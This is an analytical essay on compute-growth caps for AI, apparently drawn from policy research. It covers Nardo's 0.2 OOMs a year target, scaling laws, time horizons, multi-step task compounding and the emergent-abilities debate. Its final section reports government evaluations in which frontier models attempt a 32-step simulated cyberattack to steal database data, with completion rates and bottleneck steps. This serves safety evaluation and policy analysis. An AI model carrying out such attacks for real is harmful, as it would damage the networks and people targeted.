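# Why equal training-compute multiples may not carry equal increments of risk

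## Constant growth allowances and what they assume about risk

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and a more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it pursues goals its developer did not intend. Some people who want to slow AI development have therefore proposed limits on how fast training compute may grow. The simplest version allows the largest training runs to grow by the same multiple every year, and that multiple is the growth allowance.

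Under a constant allowance, going from one unit of compute to two counts the same as going from 50 to 100. Whether they also add the same risk depends on how risk changes as compute rises.

### Compute, effective compute and thresholds

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in operations per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an NVIDIA A100, a processor common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A training run of 10^24 FLOP would take about 5,300 of these chips a week, running at full speed.

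Numbers of this size are easier to compare in orders of magnitude (OOMs). One OOM is a tenfold increase, two are a hundredfold increase, and a doubling is about 0.3 OOMs. Growth of 0.2 OOMs a year means multiplying by 10^0.2, or about 1.58, each year, which is an annual increase of 58%.

Actual growth is much faster than that. The training compute of frontier language models (the most advanced of their time) has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026. That is 0.7 OOMs a year, or a doubling every 5.2 months. The 90% confidence interval is fourfold to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's research summary lists Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, as the largest known training run. Rapid growth began well before 2020. Epoch AI's *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models* found that the compute used to train notable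 models grew about 4.1-fold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

Better algorithms also improve models, because they get the same performance out of fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms since a reference date, so it includes both sources of progress. If a new method needs a tenth of the operations of an older one, a 10^25 FLOP run with the new method has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP measured against the older one.

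Nobody knows the size of this gain precisely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates an improvement of roughly two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about nine times a year for the models with the best algorithms, with estimates ranging from three to 40. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) combines hardware and algorithms, and estimates that effective compute from pre-training, the large initial training run, is growing more than tenfold a year.

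*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023 to innovations whose benefit depends on the scale of the training run, so the measured rate of progress changes with the choice of reference model. If that is right, a cap on compute would also slow part of the algorithmic gain, and one could not simply add today's rate of algorithmic progress to the allowance. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using effective compute for now, partly because researchers have not agreed on which measure of performance should define it.

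A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a model could add substantially to severe harm unless safeguards are in place. AI companies set these thresholds in their safety policies. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), for example, identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm and sets its thresholds at the minimal abilities a model would need to follow them. The December 2025 version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the AI evaluation organization METR, finds capability thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it covers. It lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research as the most common concerns. One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. These thresholds describe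 what a model can do, and it is much harder to determine how much compute a model needs to reach them.

### The 0.2 OOMs a year target

The best-known proposal for a constant allowance dates from March 2023, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. In *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, Nardo (2023) called on all nations, organisations and individuals to keep the growth of training runs below 0.2 OOMs a year from 2020 until 2050. Nardo modelled the target on the 2°C target in climate policy, a single number that people with different reasons and policies could all support.

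The schedule starts from 10^24 FLOP in 2022, roughly the size of the largest runs then. In year Y, the base-10 logarithm of the ceiling is 24 + 0.2 × (Y − 2022). The ceiling doubles every 18 months and rises a hundredfold every decade.

| Year | Largest permitted training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 3.98 × 10^23 |
| 2022 | 1.00 × 10^24 |
| 2026 | 6.31 × 10^24 |
| 2027 | 1.00 × 10^25 |
| 2032 | 1.00 × 10^26 |
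| 2037 | 1.00 × 10^27 |
| 2050 | 3.98 × 10^29 |

These limits are tight. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* puts GPT-4's training compute at an estimated 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which the schedule would not have allowed before March 2029. The same formula would not have allowed Grok 4 until the middle of 2035. Nardo deliberately set the starting point in the past because, if the ceiling began wherever the frontier stood on the day of an agreement, anyone who wanted a looser limit would have a reason to stall the talks. One commenter thought this choice would make the proposal fail, since every developer without a model comparable to GPT-4 would be agreeing to second-class status until 2029.

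The proposal's suggested measure, the "effective training footprint", also accounts for algorithms. If a major innovation cuts the compute needed for a given score by some factor, the footprint of models that use it rises by the same factor. This rule would be severe if it applied to all algorithmic progress. Even a twofold gain a year, the low end of the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, would add 0.3 OOMs a year to the footprint. That exceeds the allowance, so raw training compute would have to shrink by about a fifth each year. The rule could be read more mildly, since it covers only "major" innovations.

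Laws that mention training compute mostly use it instead as a fixed threshold above which extra duties apply. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, a size that Nardo's schedule would first permit in 2027. A threshold can also move with the frontier. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028, whereas a threshold set one order of magnitude below the largest training run would cover a median of 14 to 16 new models a year. These forecasts are useful for planning a regulator's workload, but they don't estimate how dangerous any of those models would be.

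Nardo did not claim that equal multiples carry equal risk. The proposal deliberately offers no justification for the figure of 0.2, so that people with different justifications can all support it. A commenter who liked the idea of holding GPT-4 back until 2029 promptly asked why there should be a fixed exponential increase at all, and whether it was meant to let off steam in the AI industry, to get advanced AI within our lifetimes, or to look reasonable to policymakers. The commenter would have preferred a moratorium until understanding of AI had progressed by some measure, and observed that climate targets do not include a fixed temperature increase per decade. The reply was that the target would in effect be a moratorium until 2029, because GPT-4 had already overshot it. This is true, but it doesn't justify the increases allowed after 2029.

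The climate comparison is a good one, though the 2°C target limits a level of warming and the 0.2 OOMs target limits a rate of growth. Limiting the rate makes sense as a way to limit danger only if we also assume something about how much danger each step brings.

In August 2026, AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* raised a similar objection to another kind of constant rule it had considered, which would hold the share of compute that companies may spend on AI research to a fixed percentage. It argued that most of the time gained would come at relatively low levels of capability, whereas slowing down matters most later.

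### When equal multiples add equal risk

To write the assumption down, let C be the compute of the largest training run as a multiple of today's, and let x be the base-10 logarithm of C, so that x is 0 today and 1 at ten times today's compute. Let R(x) be the risk, meaning the chance of severe harm over some fixed period while models trained with that much compute are in use, with safeguards and everything else unchanged.

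Multiplying compute by m moves x by a step d = log10(m), wherever one starts. The risk that this step adds is

R(x + d) − R(x) ≈ R′(x) × d,

where R′(x) is the slope of the risk curve at x. The approximation is good for small steps. A constant allowance keeps d the same every year, so the added risk stays the same only if the slope does too. For that to hold at every starting point and for every size of step, R must be a straight line in x.

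A straight line in x means that risk rises with the logarithm of compute. Going from 10 to 100 times today's compute adds as much risk as going from 1 to 10 times, though it takes ten times as many extra operations. If risk were proportional to compute, each doubling would add twice as much risk as the one before. Because a probability cannot exceed 100%, a rising straight line can describe only part of the curve.

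What happens near a capability threshold? Suppose, purely as an illustration, that

R(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−4(x − 1))).

This is an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at x = 1, so the threshold lies at ten times today's compute. The formula is invented, so nothing calculated from it estimates real risk.

| Compute (today = 1) | Level of risk (invented) | Added by the latest doubling | Time needed at 0.2 OOMs a year |
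|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | – | – |
| 2 | 5.8% | 4 points | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 16.9% | 11 points | 3 years |
| 8 | 40.4% | 24 points | 4.5 years |
| 16 | 69.3% | 29 points | 6 years |
| 32 | 88.3% | 19 points | 7.5 years |

Each row uses the same 18 months of allowance, but the doubling that crosses the threshold adds about seven times as much risk as the one that starts from today's level. After the midpoint, the increments shrink. A sixth doubling would bring the risk to 96% but add only about 8 points, fewer than the second did.

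The result depends heavily on the 4 in the formula, which sets how abruptly risk rises around the threshold. If the 4 were a 1, the five doublings would add 6.3, 7.0, 7.4, 7.5 and 7.3 points. On that curve, which is also invented, a constant allowance would permit nearly equal increases in risk. A threshold alone therefore doesn't support the objection to a constant allowance. Risk must also climb steeply within a few doublings, and some of those doublings must lie ahead.

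### Level, increment and pace

Arguments about growth limits often conflate three quantities: the level of risk, the risk added per multiple of compute, and the risk added per year.

The level of risk, R(x), can be high while the increments are small, as in the last row of the table. Someone who watched only the increments would then conclude that the danger was passing when it was greatest. Freezing compute reduces the increment to zero but leaves the level unchanged, so people would still face that risk for as long as the models stayed in use.

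The risk added by each multiple depends on the shape of the curve and where on it the multiple begins, not on how fast compute grows. In the invented example, the five doublings add about 86 points whether they take seven and a half years, as under the 0.2 OOMs target, or 26 months, as at the current pace. This makes the starting point very important in a scheme like Nardo's, since a lower starting ceiling puts the first years of growth on a different part of the curve, even if the yearly multiple is the same.

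The risk added per year is the slope of the curve multiplied by the speed at which x grows, and a growth allowance limits that speed. On the invented curve, a first year of growth at 0.2 OOMs adds about 2 points, while a first year at 0.7 OOMs would add 21. Even under the slower rule, the yearly increase in risk is not constant, and the year that straddles the threshold adds almost 20 points. Slower growth gives people more time, but the value of that time depends on whether they use it to build safeguards that lower the whole curve.

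Algorithmic progress also complicates the yearly figure. If risk depends on effective compute and algorithms become twice as efficient each year, a cap of 0.2 OOMs a year on raw compute growth lets effective compute grow by about 0.5 OOMs a year. Effective compute would then reach a threshold ten times its current level in two years instead of five.

### What the risk curve is made of

No one can measure R(x) directly. It combines several relationships, each of which can be nonlinear. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which training compute correlates with a model's loss (its error at predicting data), loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk. Because none of these correlations is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". To examine whether equal compute multiples add equal risk, it helps to divide the chain slightly differently, into the steps from compute to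 ability, from ability to completed dangerous tasks, and from completed tasks to harm.

If A(x) is ability, T(A) the rate at which a model completes dangerous tasks, and H(T) the resulting harm, then R(x) = H(T(A(x))), with R now measured as harm. The slope of the whole is the product of the slopes of the parts:

R′(x) = H′(T) × T′(A) × A′(x).

Equal multiples add equal risk only if this product stays constant. It could stay constant even if the separate links are curved, provided the curves cancel out, but there is no general reason to expect that.

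The relationship between training compute and ability has already changed once in recent years. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without such reasoning. Epoch AI gives a single growth rate for training compute since 2020, fivefold a year. Dividing the yearly gains by that rate gives about 20 points per OOM of compute, up from fewer than 9. This estimate is crude because new training methods and other inputs also raise the score.

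The number of tasks a model can complete may not rise steadily with its test scores. An attack or a laboratory procedure usually has many steps, and a model that fails at one may not finish. A series of modest gains in ability can therefore have little effect for a long time before a further modest gain has a large one.

Finally, how much harm completed tasks cause depends on attackers, defenders and victims. A standard measure is expected harm, which is the number of attempts, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. Training compute most directly affects the chance of success. Heim and Koessler list several factors outside the model that also matter, including how many malicious actors there are and how willing they are to use AI, whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and how well institutions cope with emergencies. Any of these can change while compute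 stays the same, so the same multiple of compute can add different amounts of risk in different years.

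## From training compute to completed tasks

The link from training compute to ability is the most regular in the chain, but whether a model completes a particular dangerous task is harder to predict.

### Scaling laws and time horizons

Language models learn by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and loss measures their error at this task. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as developers add compute, data or parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Most scaling laws are power laws. Under a power law, multiplying compute by a given factor always cuts the reducible loss, the part that training can remove, by the same percentage. With an illustrative exponent of −0.05, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by 11%, whether from 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26.

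*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) cites scaling curves that span more than seven orders of magnitude, but the formulas for such curves have needed correction. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (Shu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Kaplan and colleagues used models of up to 1.5 billion parameters to work out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more data. Later work found that their law greatly underestimated the data needed, and many developers have since followed the newer "Chinchilla" law. Two runs that use the same amount of compute can therefore end with different losses, depending on how close each comes to the best (or "compute-optimal") division.

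A low loss does no harm by itself, so the tasks a model can complete are a more useful guide to risk. METR's time horizon, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A task's length is the time a skilled person would need to do it. METR's researchers gave models tasks of many lengths, fitted a curve to the success rates, and found the length at which the curve passes 50%. On software tasks, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

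What would happen to this trend if compute grew more slowly? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, answer with a model of two equations. Let Y be the time horizon, C training compute, and A the multiplier from better algorithms, so that AC is effective compute. The horizon depends only on effective compute:

Y = F(AC).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute spent on experiments, then

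dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ,

where a higher β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly, and a higher λ means that extra experiments help more.

Now write g for the growth rate of each quantity, and ε for the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. The first equation gives

g_Y = ε × (g_C + g_A).

Dividing the second equation by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It can hold steady only if the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast, which means that g_A = (λ/β) × g_E. If companies also keep dividing their compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the rate of the total, g, and

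g_Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Horizons and compute both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues infer that ε was constant too, which makes F a power law. Halving the growth rate of compute would then halve the growth rate of the horizon, and a constant growth allowance would make the horizon grow by a constant percentage each year. This is the strongest argument for treating equal multiples of compute as equally risky, but it depends on experimental compute slowing along with training compute. Nardo's ceiling applies only to training runs, so if companies kept expanding their experiments at the old pace, algorithms would keep improving and the horizon's growth would slow by less.

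Two quantities can grow steadily over the same six years without one causing the other. Whitfill and colleagues therefore also looked within two model families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share algorithms but differ in compute. They tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and estimated other horizons from benchmark scores. They fitted a single slope to the resulting 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for the starting levels (the shared-slope R²).

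The Llama models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, were all trained on the same text, so the ratio of data to parameters changed with size. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the amount a compute-optimal run would have needed to reach the same loss, which raised the R² to 0.949. They estimate that ε is about 0.45. With the same algorithms, ten times the compute would then multiply the horizon by 2.8, and doubling the horizon would take 4.6 times the compute.

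The evidence is thin, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. It covers two families and about four orders of magnitude of compute, and the line levels off somewhat at the top. A curve with diminishing returns fits slightly better, with an R² of 0.972. If that curve is right, a slowdown in compute would delay progress more than the line implies. OpenAI projects that its compute will grow more slowly from about 2028. A one-week horizon would then arrive seven years late under the curve, compared with two under the line.

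The model also assumes that compute is the only bottleneck to better algorithms. This rules out self-sustaining software progress, in which AI systems improve algorithms fast enough to keep accelerating without more compute. Adding human researchers as a second input makes little difference, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45% rather than 50%.

### Tasks with many steps

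Even if the horizon grows by the same percentage every year, the chance of completing a given task does not rise by the same amount every year. Suppose a task has n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of completing the task is then p^n.

Suppose a task has 32 steps, the same number as a simulated cyberattack that evaluators use to test models. Suppose also, purely for illustration, that the failure rate at each step starts at 20% and halves each time training compute grows by the same multiple.

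| Equal steps in compute | Failure rate at each step (invented) | Chance of completing all 32 steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0.1% | – |
| 1 | 10% | 3.4% | 3 points |
| 2 | 5% | 19.4% | 16 points |
| 3 | 2.5% | 44.5% | 25 points |
| 4 | 1.25% | 66.9% | 22 points |

As the success rate on single steps rises from 80% to 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%, the chance of completing the whole task rises from almost nothing to two in three. The third increase in compute adds more than seven times as much to that chance as the first. A fifth would add 15 percentage points, because the gains shrink as the chance approaches 100%. Someone who tested only single steps might conclude that progress was coming to an end.

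When the failure rate per step, f, is small, the success rate (1 − f)^n is close to e^(−nf), where nf is the expected number of failures in n steps. Plotted against halvings of f, the success rate rises fastest when nf equals 1, where it is about 37% and gains about 25 percentage points per halving. A 64-step task follows almost the same curve as a 32-step task, one halving later. Making a task longer therefore delays the steep part of the curve but doesn't make it steeper. How fast a model passes through the steep part depends on how much compute it takes to halve f.

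Under this formula, the longest task that a model completes half the time has ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, or about 0.69/f, so halving the failure rate doubles the horizon. By Whitfill and colleagues' estimate, each doubling takes 4.6 times the compute, or 0.66 OOMs, if algorithms stand still. That would take a little over three years at 0.2 OOMs a year, and just under one year at the current 0.7. The success rate on a task of fixed length would rise by at most about 38 percentage points per OOM. At their midpoints, the invented S-curve with a 4 in its exponent rises by 100 points per OOM, and the version with a 1 rises by 25. Compounding over many steps therefore does make equal compute multiples produce unequal gains in the success rate, but on these figures the result is closer to the gentle curve than to the abrupt one. The figures combine an invented failure rate with a slope estimated from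 two model families, and they could easily be off by a factor of two.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use the same formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests of short tasks can hide progress. A small rise in the success rate per step, from 99% to 99.5%, doubles the 50% horizon from about 69 steps to about 138. To test this, the researchers gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers. In each turn a model had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. The models had a complete plan and all the knowledge they needed, so they could fail only in carrying out the plan.

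All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, even though first-turn accuracy had almost no room to improve.

### Retries, hard steps and linked failures

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the p^n formula is only a baseline, because a model can recover from an error and one error can affect the next.

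Suppose a model notices each failed step and retries it once, with the same chance of success. A 20% failure rate per step then falls to 4%, and the model completes the 32-step task 27% of the time instead of 0.1%. Halving the failure rate per attempt to 10% raises this to 72%. With retries, task success rises earlier and more steeply, because halving the failure rate per attempt cuts the failure rate per step to a quarter. Real retries help less than this. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports that a coding agent running GPT-4 eventually got its edits right 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once an edit had failed.

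Restarting the whole task also raises the chance of success. If each attempt has a 3.4% chance of succeeding, 20 independent attempts have about an even chance of at least one success. How many attempts someone gets depends on what they lose by failing and on whether a failed attempt alerts the victim.

In some tasks, one step is much harder than the rest. If 31 steps never fail and the last fails 80% of the time, the whole task succeeds 20% of the time. Halving the last step's failure rate three times raises the task's success rate to 60%, then 80%, then 90%. The gains shrink from the start, and the number of steps hardly matters. If the model cannot do the hard step at all, the task always fails, however reliable the other 31 steps become.

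Failures also tend to cluster. In software engineering tasks, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) found that a step was wrong 40.4% of the time after a wrong step and 3.0% of the time after a correct one. If those rates held throughout a long run, about 4.8% of steps would be wrong. Putting that overall rate into the formula gives a 21% chance of 32 correct steps in a row. The true chance would be about 38%, because a model that has made no mistakes so far has only a 3% chance of failing at the next step.

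*Beyond pass@1* (2026) also concludes that failures are positively correlated, but infers that this makes long tasks exponentially less reliable. That can't be true in general, since for a given average failure rate, clustered errors leave more runs error-free. Correlation does lower reliability when a mistake the model could otherwise have repaired leads to others first.

Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong answers into the record of a model's earlier turns and found that the more errors the record contained, the more the model made later. Making models larger did not reduce this effect, but having them reason in writing before answering eliminated it.

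*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analysed 10,664 runs and compared several curves for how success falls as tasks get longer. The geometric curve, which p^n gives, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, the decline looked more like a cliff, with strong models staying almost perfect up to some length and then failing.

METR's data depart from the formula in the other direction. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Ord suggested that AI agents have a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, counted in human working time. Doubling the length of a task would then square the probability of success, and the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR found that models' 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter of their 50% horizons, so success falls more gradually with task length than a constant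 failure rate implies. In 2026, Ord concluded instead that the failure rate probably declines as a task goes on.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot show that the failure rate falls during a task. A mixture of easy and hard tasks would produce the same pattern even if the failure rate within each task were constant, because the long tasks that agents complete would mostly be the easy ones. If Ord's later view is right, long attacks are easier than the simple formula suggests. If instead tasks only differ in difficulty, the average success rate across many software tasks can rise gradually with compute while the chance of completing one particular dangerous task rises steeply.

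### The dispute over emergent abilities

Before anyone measured time horizons, researchers had noticed that some test scores stayed flat over several orders of magnitude of compute and then jumped. Wei and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in 2022. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from smaller models.

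GPT-3 models scored close to zero on three-digit addition until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP of training compute, when performance rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made the same jump at about 10^23 FLOP. On Word in Context, a test of whether a model understands how a word is used, GPT-3 did no better than guessing even at about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the cause. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP without any major change in design.

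If dangerous abilities behave like this, risk could climb even more abruptly than on the steeper of the two invented S-curves.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the tests. The argument uses the p^n formula again. Suppose a model's chance of getting one token right rises smoothly with its size. If a test gives credit only when all L tokens of an answer are right, the score is roughly that chance to the power of L, which stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs. If the test instead counts the wrong tokens, the score for the same answers improves smoothly.

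*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from how answers are scored, using GPT-3 models on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The jumps disappeared when the scoring counted wrong tokens instead of wrong answers. With enough added test questions to detect very low success rates, even the smaller models scored above chance on whole answers. The paper also reviewed the emergent abilities that researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that more than 92% appeared under two scoring rules. One required an exact match with the right answer. The other, for multiple-choice questions, gave credit only if the model rated the right option as the most likely, so a small change in probability could turn a zero into a one.

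Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could hide gradual progress, and found that loss on six BIG-Bench tasks had been improving even where scores were flat. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that their paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

Later work has found jumps that remain when the scoring method changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on two large multiple-choice tests, MMLU and C-Eval. Both accuracy and the probability that the models gave to the right answer began to rise only once loss fell below a certain level. That probability can change by any amount, so it should have shown any gradual progress before then.

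Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They studied small models of 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that differed only in their random starting values. When the models had to continue a repeated sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. The timing varied at random between versions, and some of the smallest never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten versions of the two largest sizes succeeded.

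Baherwani and colleagues also traced each jump to the model learning an attention pattern, which determines the earlier tokens it draws on when predicting the next one. Components called attention heads produce these patterns. When the researchers copied the newly learned patterns from 16 heads into the version of the model saved just before the jump, that version gained most of the ability.

The result shows that real jumps exist, but these are tiny models and very narrow skills, so it doesn't show that a frontier model will suddenly learn to carry out an attack. Useful tasks draw on many skills. If a model can do without some of them, many small jumps at random times average out into a smooth rise in performance. If it needs all of them, it can do the task only once it has learned the last one. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, still describes the sudden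 emergence of abilities as contested.

Even if Schaeffer and colleagues are right, though, their result is less reassuring about risk than it sounds. They showed that researchers can often make a jump in scores disappear by giving partial credit. But an attacker who completes 31 of the 32 steps needed to steal a database has not stolen it. When harm occurs only if the whole task succeeds, all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure, and a jump in the score is a jump in the chance of harm. In the 32-step example, the model improves steadily, but halving its per-step failure rate twice raises its chance of success from 3% to 44%.

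Partial credit is the right measure for other harms. Someone who can do the missing step without help benefits from a model that does the other 31, and a fraud that works on some victims does damage in proportion to their number. In such cases, smooth progress in the model may well bring a smooth rise in harm. If evaluators measure single steps, smooth progress on them might also give some warning before the model can do the whole task.

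### How well training compute predicts risk

All of this assumes that training compute determines ability. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain, and is changing too fast, to support rules based on a fixed number of operations. Better data and training methods can substitute for training compute, and so can extra compute when a model is used, which a count of training operations leaves out. For instance, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Hooker adds that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP over any other number. Hooker would prefer a threshold that moves with the models released each year and an index of several measures of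 risk.

The comparison of Aya with BLOOM is only weak evidence against using compute to predict ability, because it is based on parameter counts, and a small model trained on a lot of data can use more compute than its size suggests. The models also come from different developers and different years. Within the Llama and Qwen families, where the algorithms stay the same, compute and time horizon were closely correlated. Compute seems to predict the relative ability of models built in the same way, but to do so poorly across several years of changing methods, which is a problem for a schedule as long as Nardo's.

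Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what compute thresholds are for. They see a threshold as an initial filter that picks out models for closer examination, with tests of those models generally deciding what safeguards they need. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training begins and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it. A compute threshold is also hard to evade, since a developer who cuts compute to stay under it usually gets a weaker model. Heim and Koessler accept much of the criticism, and cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

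The debate has since moved towards giving training compute a limited role. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) advise against using training compute alone and conclude that, if policymakers use it at all, it may work best as an initial filter. They add that compute has limited power to predict risk because it does not reflect how a developer distributes a model or how widely people adopt it. Some commenters on the draft called compute thresholds useful and necessary, and others wanted a firmer rejection, but every comment on the subject acknowledged significant flaws.

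The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that gains come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computing power to work out an answer, although more compute for initial training still helps. These techniques can greatly improve performance on long tasks. In Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in a single turn when it had to answer immediately, while R1, the reasoning version of the same model, completed more than 100. A rule that counted only the operations in the initial training run would treat the two models as equal.

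A growth allowance relies on compute more heavily than a filter does. If a filter flags a harmless model, evaluators can examine it and clear it, but a constant allowance sets the size of the next training run by compute alone. Heim and Koessler accept precautionary safeguards based on compute only if regulators can remove them when they prove unnecessary. Nardo's schedule does not adjust for test results, so it would permit the same growth the following year whether the latest model completed a dangerous task 3% or 44% of the time.

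## Cyber offence: from completed attacks to expected harm

The evidence on cyber offence is much better for completed attacks than for harm. Evaluators can build a computer network, let a model attack it and record how far the attack gets. They can't observe the harm the same model would cause outside the test, so researchers estimate it with formulas in which many of the numbers are guesses.

### Results on a simulated network

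*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts, Payne et al., 2026) introduced The Last Ones, a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built it. The AI model being tested starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps to steal data from a protected database. AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each run normally has a limit of 100 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes.

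In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the whole attack. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of the model. The table also draws on figures that Anterola, Ball and colleagues collected in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), and on a test of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

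| Model | Date | Average steps (of 32) | Runs completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Only five of Opus 4.5's runs had the full budget. GPT-5.5 has two figures because OpenAI reported two completions and AISI three.

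By July, according to CAISI, the most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best completion rates were 6 and 7 out of 10. The leading average had risen fairly evenly, from 11 steps to 16, 22 and 28.5. Completions had risen less evenly, staying at zero before reaching three in ten and then six or seven in ten, which the averages alone would not show.

GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview are about level on both average steps and completions. Both averaged 22 steps, and GPT-5.5 finished twice while Mythos Preview finished three times. Anterola and colleagues pair that 22-step average with six completions by a newer version of Mythos Preview, which makes the gap in completions look larger than it is.

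The averages don't show that most of the first Mythos Preview's gain over Opus 4.6 came from three runs in which it got past the point where Opus 4.6 tended to stop and completed every step. Those three runs account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps in its ten runs. Its seven failed runs therefore averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's overall average of 16.

Some steps are probably much harder than others. If every step had the same chance of failing, an average of 16 steps would imply that about 22% of runs finish, and an average of 22 steps would imply about 46%. Both models finished a smaller share of their runs than this. Anterola and colleagues note that Folkerts and colleagues identified moving between machines and getting the data out as two bottlenecks.

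Ten runs are too few to measure a completion rate precisely. If two models had the same true rate, a gap as wide as 6 to 2 would still appear about one time in six. The gap between Opus 4.6's zero and the newer Mythos Preview's six is harder to attribute to chance, since equal true rates would produce it only about 1% of the time.

Anthropic and OpenAI have not disclosed the training compute for these models, so nobody outside the companies can plot these results against it. If frontier compute kept growing at its average rate of fivefold a year, it roughly doubled between the release of Opus 4.6 and the July results. But individual models don't follow the average, and a developer can improve a model without a new release. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, AISI's second simulated network, while the newer version completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

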